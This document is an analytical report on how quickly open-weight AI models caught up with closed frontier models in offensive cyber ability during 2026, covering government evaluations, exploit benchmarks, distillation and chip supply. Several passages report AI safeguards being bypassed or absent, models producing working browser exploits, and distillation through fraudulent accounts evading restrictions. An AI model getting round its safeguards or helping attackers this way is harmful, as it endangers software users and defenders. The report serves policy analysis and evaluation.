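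The same pattern appeared outside hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found open models about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons. AISI suggested that open models might struggle more with long tasks, or that lagging developers might train harder for popular benchmarks. The second explanation fits GLM-5.2's hacking results less well, because AISI's narrow tasks are not a popular benchmark and Z.ai published no cyber scores.

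The difference between four-month and seven-month lags is also less precise than it looks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, so a model that falls just short of Opus 4.6 can have more than two months added to its lag. AISI considers its ranges weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges, although it reports broadly consistent results on the others. Irregular's independent finding is better evidence that the difference is real.

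### Real networks and real attackers

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alerts. A model can therefore make many clumsy attempts that a real security team might notice. If closed models need fewer attempts, the tests could hide that advantage, but they could equally hide weaknesses that closed and open models share. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

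AISI also didn't try especially hard to improve the open models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. In earlier work, it spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and harness for one leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of practice tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. Criminals who rely on an open model have good reason to do similar work, but the lag would shrink only if closed models gained less from it.

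Closed models are less useful to most attackers than their scores suggest, because CAISI ran its capability tests on versions without the outer layer of safeguards that blocks many requests from ordinary customers. AISI has found a way round the safeguards in every system it has tested, but some attackers may still find GLM-5.2 more useful than a stronger closed model that refuses to help or reports them.

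The time until an open model matches a closed one is different from the time until attackers can do more harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the lag between release dates, the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute, and the time until an actual attack. An attacker who can bypass a closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one, while another who gets an open model's weights on the day of release may take months to use them.

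People with little expertise may gain the most. In tests by RAND, an American policy institute, even technically trained people struggled with the harder capture-the-flag challenges when given eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. By June 2026, people without security expertise could solve all of these challenges with an AI agent, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. RAND adds that tests of attacking skill don't measure how much the same models help defenders, so a rising score doesn't by itself mean that attackers are winning.

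## The pursuit of Mythos-level cyber ability, April to December 2026

Claude Mythos Preview raised the frontier in hacking so sharply in April 2026 that earlier lags were a poor guide to how long other developers would need to match it. OpenAI came close within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the Mythos family's level in AISI's tests, and Moonshot released its weights almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

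### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges in April and completed the 32-step takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was released sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and by the end of April it had completed the same takeover in two of ten attempts in AISI's tests. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

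Ten attempts are too few to distinguish two successes from three, so OpenAI was about two weeks behind on these tests. Two weeks is far too little time to train a model in response, so the two companies must have been developing similar abilities in parallel. The lag mostly reflects when each chose to release.

But AISI had tested the early version of Mythos Preview. In May it tested the stronger version that Anthropic had given its partners, which completed the takeover in six of ten attempts. The stronger version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

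Epoch AI compared the models on its Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability built from about fifteen benchmarks. The stronger Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. By the central estimates, OpenAI was about four months of ordinary progress behind, although the intervals overlap. Many of the tests that first seemed to show a tie were nearly saturated, so even a much better model could have scored only slightly higher.

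By mid-August at the latest, publicly released closed models had caught up on the 32-step range. UK AISI and CAISI report that four of them had completed it, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts. The institutes don't name the models, so the best two could both be Anthropic's.

The two leading closed labs were therefore weeks apart at the level AISI first measured, and probably a few months apart for the version Anthropic's partners received. Other American companies were further behind. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's older Gemini 3 Pro scored zero.

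### Why Anthropic restricted the release

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability and wanted defenders to have it first. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

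That number doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Spending on the search had also risen steeply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity.

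The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploit development than for finding flaws. Earlier models could rarely get a target to run code of the attacker's choosing, whereas Mythos Preview often could. Followers may therefore already have been close to the frontier in finding flaws, but they had a long way to go in exploiting them.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. It was only modestly stronger at hacking than Mythos Preview, scoring 36.7% on CyScenarioBench.

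### Kimi K3 on ExploitBench

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. On the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The percentages include partial credit for the 16 capabilities that Epoch AI lists on the way to a complete exploit. Kimi K3 never reached the top level, where the attacker can run any code. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The gap in working exploits was therefore even larger than the gap in scores.

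UK AISI and CAISI also ran Kimi K3 on the 32-step range. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

Those score gaps are large because the leaders improved a great deal in a few months, but the lag on the range was not unusually long. Kimi K3 averaged more steps than Claude Opus 4.6 (16 steps), released on 5 February, and fewer than the early Mythos Preview (22 steps). It was therefore between 3.3 and 5.3 months behind when it launched on 16 July, and probably closer to 5.3.

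The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only a few tests, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. As in CAISI's other tests, the American models ran without their outer safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

### GLM-5.3 and the Cyber ECI

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, initially giving access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The weights were public by mid-September. Z.ai's results, as given in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show why its claim to have beaten Mythos 5 depended on the test:

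| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed within a six-hour limit | 130 | 247 |

In CyberGym, a model reads a description of a flaw in a program and must write code that makes the program crash. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, so GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead is weak evidence of parity. GLM-5.3 was well behind on the two tests that still separated the best models.

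It had nevertheless improved very quickly. Its ExploitBench score was more than twice what GLM-5.2 got in the government test, and the two models launched only two months apart. Z.ai ran the newer test itself, so part of the increase may come from a different set-up.

Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. They found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in that comparison. CAISI had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Neither description shows that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on a named test.

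Epoch AI measured the lag in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The Cyber ECI adapts the method of the general index. In June it included results from AISI's challenges and ranges, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyberGym and tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI rescaled some scores because some tasks were impossible. For instance, ExploitGym's makers estimated that 60% to 70% of its 898 vulnerabilities allow a complete exploit, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score.

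Most of the tests in the Cyber ECI measure exploit development, and only one is explicitly about defence, so the index is good for tracking the ability in which Mythos Preview stood out. But different organisations ran the tests, and the number of attempts and the harness varied, which can affect a model's position on the index.

Whether GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level depends on the date from which the six to seven months are counted back. Counting from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed as a product. Counting from Epoch's publication on 16 October gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the Mythos announcement. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results make the first reading more plausible, because GLM-5.3 was still far below Mythos 5 on both, and Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

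### Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a June model

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, is the clearest evidence of a catch-up. It compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the old ones.

The first, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the network disables weaker ways of logging in and signs its traffic cryptographically. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy.

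Both models used the same harness and standard set of hacking tools, with no internet connection. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers, and Kimi refused nothing. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the price of a successful run at about $42. If failed runs cost the same, each break-in would cost about $140 at a 30% success rate.

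With ten attempts per model, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The models' true success rates on Doing Life could therefore differ considerably despite their similar scores. Similar results on all three ranges make the comparison more convincing, but where neither model finishes a range, they can be compared only by how far they got.

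The lag depends on whether it is measured to the model's launch or to the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Beijing time, and published the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported at launch that Moonshot had promised the weights for that date.

| Starting point | Lag at launch, 24 October | Lag at weights release, 4 November |
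|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, released 9 June | 137 days (4.5 months) | 148 days (4.9 months) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | 200 days (6.6 months) | 211 days (6.9 months) |

The first row applies if Mythos 5 was the first model that could do this well on the new ranges. The second applies if Mythos Preview could have done as well in April, which is plausible because the two were nearly equal at hacking. The true lag on these ranges is probably between 4.5 and 6.9 months, very close to AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

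AISI had warned in July against assuming that the lag would stay stable. It did stay stable on ranges, but only because the followers also jumped ahead of the older trend. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, so followers who had been four to seven months behind and stayed on the trend would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro took no more than seven.

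A model can match Mythos 5 on three ranges and still be well behind it on ExploitBench, because an attack on a range may depend more on planning, stolen passwords and poorly configured machines than on writing a difficult exploit. Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber ability before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that the company specifically measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

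The reduction also makes the lag a less reliable measure of what Moonshot can build, because the company may have had a stronger hacking model than the one it released. AISI tested the right version for estimating misuse, since that is the version people can download. Someone with enough skill and computing power might restore some of the lost ability by training the model further.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also trails the best closed models of December. AISI notes that Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier of June and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's general index by November. That score was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. The general index doesn't measure how far the frontier in hacking moved after June, but it would be surprising if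 hacking ability had not improved while general ability rose so fast.

Mythos 5 was already six months old when AISI published its comparison. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks the leaders' models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, the best closed model in December could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as Mythos 5 could.

### When attackers get the ability

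How long defenders have before attacks begin also depends on the attacker, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* offers a way to calculate the difference.

A well-funded attacker has several routes to a substitute. It could steal a closed model's weights, buy access through an intermediary, train its own model on the closed one's answers or wait for a foreign release. In the paper's model each route has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, and the attacker needs only one to work. The rates therefore add up:

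average wait = 1 / (sum of the rates of all routes)

If attackers have two independent routes to a capability and each would take two years on average, the average wait for whichever comes first is one year. Attackers who could obtain a closed model illicitly would therefore wait at most about 148 days, the time between Mythos 5 and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. A small criminal group with no other route would wait roughly that long or longer.

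Giving defenders early access works only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before a comparable model becomes public. If defenders deploy at rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at rate *λ* and the early-access period lasts for time *τ*, the chance that a given defender is ready in time is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The paper's baseline for sophisticated attackers is an assumed rate of 0.95 per year, or an average wait of just over a year. If the early-access period lasted the 211 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, a defender who needs three months on average to install protections would have a 76% chance of being ready in time, and one who needs a year would have a 35% chance. Under these assumptions, organisations that patch slowly would benefit much more from patching faster than from a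 longer lag.

Restricting a model can also give sophisticated attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than ordinary companies and volunteer programmers do. But publishing the weights also gives the ability to opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have had little chance of getting it. The paper finds that either policy can be better, depending on how quickly each group gets the ability and how much damage each type of attacker can do. Nobody has measured those quantities well enough to settle the question for Mythos-level models.

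An attacker who wants to run the model privately needs many specialised chips as well as the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Using Moonshot's service is far easier and was possible eleven days before the weights came out. Moonshot could ban abusive accounts there, but the model never refused in AISI's tests, which suggests that it would do little to stop an attacker.

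### Firefox and "Black October"

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could attack real software after a security fix was published but before it reached users' computers. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. Visiting a web page was enough to expose a user's files.

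On Epoch's index, this model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That lag did not protect Firefox, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the target, which may not be the best one available.

The $1,000 figure excludes the cost of setting up. The Firefox experiments involved seven people and cost more than $100,000 in total, including building a realistic test environment. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. An attack therefore costs far less once someone has built the set-up, and access to the weights alone does not make a beginner dangerous. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. The model had used a previously unknown flaw, which they reported to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

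Nathan Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and more than a month after its weights were released there was little public evidence of harm. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", then followed and included flaws in the coding platform GitLab.

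In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, but still expected people to manage it. Lambert used the Firefox result to explain that an exploit alone does not cause a disaster, because an attacker must also set up the malicious page and get people to visit it.

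Neither the quiet month nor Black October tests the original claim well. A month may be too short for attackers to build working operations around a new model. The October disclosures were of flaws that people found and reported, perhaps in many cases with closed models that defenders had been using since April. To attribute harm to open weights, investigators would need to know which models attackers used and what the attackers could have done without them.

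Some attackers and defenders used openly available AI before a Mythos-level open model existed. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used such models to help fend off an intrusion attempt by OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder.

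## Why some capabilities are matched sooner than others

Open-weight developers took fourteen months to match GPT-4 at chat, and no more than seven to match Anthropic's Mythos models at attacking simulated networks. The difference is partly due to the capabilities themselves, and partly to the three years between the two cases and how each study measured the lag.

### The four lags side by side

| Capability | Test | Leader | Follower | Lag | Kind of lag |
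|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | ECI | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 months | Time to match |
| Reasoning | SemiAnalysis composite | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 8.5 months | Time to match |
| Long inputs | AA-LCR | o3, 16 April 2025 | Qwen3 235B, July 2025 (2.3 points short) | 3 months | Time to match |
| Agentic coding | SemiAnalysis composite | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 6 months | Time to match |
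| Cyber, single tasks | AISI narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 4.3 months | Backward-looking |
| Cyber, whole network | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 6.7 months | Backward-looking |
| Cyber, hardened network | AISI's new ranges | Claude Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights 4 November 2026 | 4.9 months | Backward-looking |

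"Time to match" is how long it takes for any follower to reach a chosen leader's score. It tends to be slightly too long, because the first follower to reach that score often beats it by a clear margin. The backward-looking rows depend on which followers the evaluator tested.

Only a few of these rows are fairly comparable. The reasoning and agentic rows come from the same study and follow the same rule, although half of the agentic tests are not about coding. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on both single tasks and a whole network, so neither the follower nor the date can explain the difference between 4.3 and 6.7 months. The chat row differs from the cyber rows in test, developers and year, so comparing them is poor evidence that chat is harder to match than offensive cyber.

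Following one model across many tests is more informative. At release, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 7.4 months behind on the ECI. Its two cyber lags fall between those figures. CAISI also placed its hacking ability two months closer to the frontier than its overall ability. Kimi K3 was 4.9 months behind on the ECI and between 3.3 and 5.3 months behind on The Last Ones. Lagging developers therefore seem to take longer to catch up in cyber than on popular tests of coding and office work, but no longer than in general ability.

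### Does each catch-up take half as long as the last?

Cloutier and colleagues claim that the time open models need to match the first closed model of an era has halved with each new era. Their three catch-up times are 20, 8.5 and 4.8 months, so each is roughly half the one before. But three times give only two ratios, and other reasonable choices of leader break the pattern:

| | Chat | Reasoning | Agentic |
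|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders behind the claim | ChatGPT: 20 months | o1-preview: 8.5 months | Claude Opus 4.5: 4.8 months |
| Other reasonable leaders | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 17 months | Full version of o1: 5.7 months | GPT-5.2: 6 months |

In the second row, the catch-up time falls by two-thirds and then stops falling. The study's choice of benchmarks is another choice that could have been different.

Leaders also began releasing models faster. Cloutier and colleagues report that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each era's catch-up time by its release interval gives a lag of 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 releases, or 3.7 in the third era if GPT-5.2 is taken as the leader. Followers have stayed two to four releases behind throughout, so the whole industry may have sped up without followers gaining on leaders.

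Offensive cyber provides a rough test of whether the time to match the frontier keeps halving. If it had halved again, open-weight developers would have matched the next big jump in about 2.4 months. Moonshot took 4.9 months to match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, or 6.9 months if Mythos Preview could already have done as well in April. The comparison is loose because SemiAnalysis does not treat hacking as an era and used different tests.

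Broader measurements don't show steady halving either. The average lag across Dborin's 18 measures stayed flat, and the WeirdML analysis found that the lag had grown since January 2025. It is believable that the lag fell from more than a year in the chat era to well under a year in the reasoning era, but the evidence for a regular decline since then is weak.

### Six possible causes

Direct evidence supports two causes. Lagging developers reuse published methods, and models improve quickly at tasks that a program can check. Developers also train models to do well on public tests and use rival models' outputs as training data, but nobody has measured how many months either practice saves. Scarce chips and restricted releases plausibly matter too, but their effects are even harder to isolate.

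Each cause predicts a different pattern of lags:

| Cause | Chat | Long-context reasoning | Agentic coding | Offensive cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No clear prediction | Short | No clear prediction | Long |
| Automatic checks | Long | Short for mathematics, long for documents | Short | Short for single tasks, long for whole attacks |
| Public targets | Short | Short for exam questions, long for million-token inputs | Short | Long until developers start to publish cyber scores |
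| Distillation | Short | Short | Short | Long |
| Scarce chips | Short | Long for million-token inputs | Long for tasks of many hours | Long for whole attacks |
| Restricted releases | No effect | No effect | No effect | Long |
| Measured lag | 14 months | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8 to 6 months | 4.3 to 6.9 months |

The chat column is the least useful for choosing between causes. Several of the causes would produce a short lag in chat, yet the measured lag is the longest. That may only be because the followers were inexperienced in 2023.

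### Published methods

A developer that knows which approach worked can skip many of the experiments that failed. For this reason, scaling01 considers catching up easier than leading. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead, then others identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap.

Reasoning fits this account best. The major labs were already publishing research on it by mid-2024, and DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after o1-preview. AliceAI's developers adopted Kimi Delta Attention, which is more direct evidence of reuse, but there one follower borrowed from another. Leaders can read the same papers, so a published method narrows the gap only if it gives followers something the leaders already had.

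Knowing that a capability is possible also doesn't ensure that a developer can match it quickly. Google offered a million-token context window in February 2024, and Moonshot took 29 months to do the same.

Followers may not need a separate recipe for cyber, which would otherwise be slow to match because labs have good reason to keep quiet about how they train models to hack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results on expert-level tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Each was about 20 points above its developer's previous model in the comparison, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7. The two jumps came within weeks of each other, too close together for one company to have copied the other. One explanation is that hacking skill is a by-product of progress in coding and working independently. If so, a follower that catches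 up in those areas will also gain much of the hacking ability, which fits cyber lags that are no longer than the lags in general ability.

### Tasks that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This training is cheapest when a program can do the scoring. A program can run a software project's tests or check whether a model has found the hidden flag in a hacking exercise, but judging whether a conversation is good takes people or another AI model.

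Many training methods compare attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If *p* is the chance of success and *n* is the number of attempts, then:

chance of getting both successes and failures = 1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a model gets each step of an attack right 70% of the time and makes 16 attempts. If it practises one step at a time, it will almost always get a useful mixture of successes and failures. But if it must complete 32 such steps before it scores anything, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 0.02%. At 90% per step, that chance rises to 43%. Trainers can reduce the problem by giving partial credit, but whole attacks should still take longer to learn than single tasks, and improve quickly once the separate steps become reliable. GLM-5.2's lags of 4.3 and 6.7 months fit this well.

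The change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to an experiment. Both models use the same base model, according to Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so every improvement came from post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Z.ai called the new cyber abilities "emergent", but Axios reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

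The gains were large for two months' work. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score, and eWeek reported that it also improved by 50% on Z.ai's internal coding test. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, and GLM-5.2 had never finished a scenario. Post-training can also include material distilled from other models, so practice alone may not explain the gains.

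Coding was the only one of Dborin's 18 measures on which the lag fell sharply, which supports the same explanation. But the leading labs use reinforcement learning too, so although automatic checks explain why a capability improves quickly, the lag shrinks only if followers gain more from them than leaders do. Followers can also catch up without such checks, since Kimi K3 came within 31 Elo points of Claude Fable 5 at producing business documents, which no simple program can grade.

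### Public targets

Practice tasks modelled on public tests probably account for part of open models' shorter lag on public tests than on private ones.

In cyber, the measured gap depends on which public test is used. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym but far lower on ExploitBench. CyberGym only requires a model to cause a crash, which is easy to check and to practise but falls well short of a useful attack. noze notes that the paper introducing CyberGym reported 759 crashes, from which people confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

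ExploitBench is public too, so publication alone can't explain a short lag. Developers also have to care about the score. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2 but featured several for GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on ExploitBench. Z.ai changed its training at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much its new interest in these tests contributed to the higher score.

Hardly any popular tests use inputs near a million tokens. This would suggest a longer lag at that length, because developers have few targets to aim at, but it also means nobody can measure the lag.

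### Distillation

A model that learns only by trial and error has to hit on a good solution before training can reinforce it. Distillation provides solutions from the start. The follower sends tasks to the leader's model and trains on the answers, and on the written reasoning if that is available. scaling01 also counts it as distillation when the stronger model grades a weaker model's work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that labs commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but complained that these companies had broken its terms of service and evaded its regional restrictions.

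In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The advisory says the campaigns began by late 2024 and calls distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategies. According to the advisory, the companies bought access through grey-market intermediaries, switched automatically to another route when one was blocked, and extracted the models' chains of thought. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory also lists the American models each company targeted.

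Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had used talks that July to defend distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

There is good evidence that large-scale distillation took place, although the accusers are a competitor and a rival government. It is much less clear how much distillation shortened the lag. The advisory claims that development times became "significantly shorter", but its summary doesn't give a number of months.

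The developers that distilled the most are not consistently the ones closest to the frontier. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, yet Moonshot and Z.ai released the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier in 2026. Anthropic's February report did not name Z.ai. These numbers cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and some exchanges are far more useful than others, but they suggest that distillation alone is not enough to catch up.

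Timing limits what distillation can do. The Decoder reported that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5, which had come out only 37 days before K3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers suggested Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for GLM-5.2, but Opus 4.8 was just 19 days older than Z.ai's model. A few weeks may be enough to influence the last stage of training, but not pretraining. If followers used distillation this way, they should be closest to the frontier in skills that models acquire late in training, such as agentic coding, and further behind in what depends on pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining was eight months behind fits that pattern.

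scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unnatural acceleration in Chinese scores. On the Artificial Analysis index, the two fastest Chinese labs began to improve faster than the American ones between August and October 2025, well after the campaigns in the advisory began. scaling01 did not trust the method, and suggested that choosing the two most successful labs or a lucky period could also explain the result.

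Sources also disagree about whether a distilled model can outperform the original. A White House memorandum of 23 April stated that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). Lebovic replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1. Just after Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's contest for building web pages, ahead of the American models it had supposedly copied, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 was the first model to challenge the idea that Chinese labs were "just distilling American intelligence".

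A follower that beats its source at something must have added work of its own, but it could have started from distilled examples and then improved through reinforcement learning. Angelopoulos's argument therefore shows that K3 is more than a copy, but copying may still have been important.

### Is there less hacking output to copy?

Anthropic and other leading labs block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a follower that trains on their models' answers will get plenty of ordinary code but few working exploits. scaling01 therefore predicted that if Chinese developers relied heavily on this method, known as distillation, their models would be weaker at hacking than at other things. The Decoder used the same reasoning to explain Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers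 could hardly reach.

K3's cyber results roughly fit the idea that safeguards slow followers down. Safeguards block exploit writing most directly, and K3 never wrote a complete exploit. It did better at attacking networks, which depends more on planning and using tools, skills a follower could learn from harmless agentic work.

But the score gap on ExploitBench makes cyber look more unusual than it is. The leaders had just improved enormously at exploits, so any follower a few months behind would have trailed by a wide margin. On The Last Ones, K3's lag was about the same as its lag in general ability. No one has published a lag for ExploitBench, because calculating one requires knowing when a closed model first reached K3's score of 32%.

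Followers then improved without the blocked answers. GLM-5.3 made its large gain on ExploitBench after practising on cyber tasks. It still trailed Mythos 5, so the blocked answers may have slowed its progress, but they did not stop it. Some American companies also trailed badly, such as Meta on Irregular's multi-stage attacks, so a lab can be weak at hacking for reasons unrelated to distilling Claude, including a lack of interest.

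The suggestion is plausible for exploit writing but poorly supported for cyber as a whole. A better test would compare followers that distilled a lot with those that distilled little, on both exploits and ordinary programming of equal difficulty. Moonshot has made this test harder by deliberately reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

### Computing power and chip controls

More chips allow a developer to train larger models, run more experiments and give a model more practice. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. New capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would need:

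ln(7.2) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2 years

to reach the leader's present level. The measured lags are only a fraction of that, so national computing power cannot be the main thing that determines them. Cheaper training methods, distillation and published research may have made up much of the difference. The calculation is crude, however, because each country divides its chips among many companies and uses a large share to serve customers.

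The evidence on model size is similarly mixed. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, though different testers ran the two models. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about a ninth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Size may matter more among the largest models. scaling01 cites a rumour that Mythos has about ten trillion parameters and expects a new generation of such models to be hard for Chinese labs to match.

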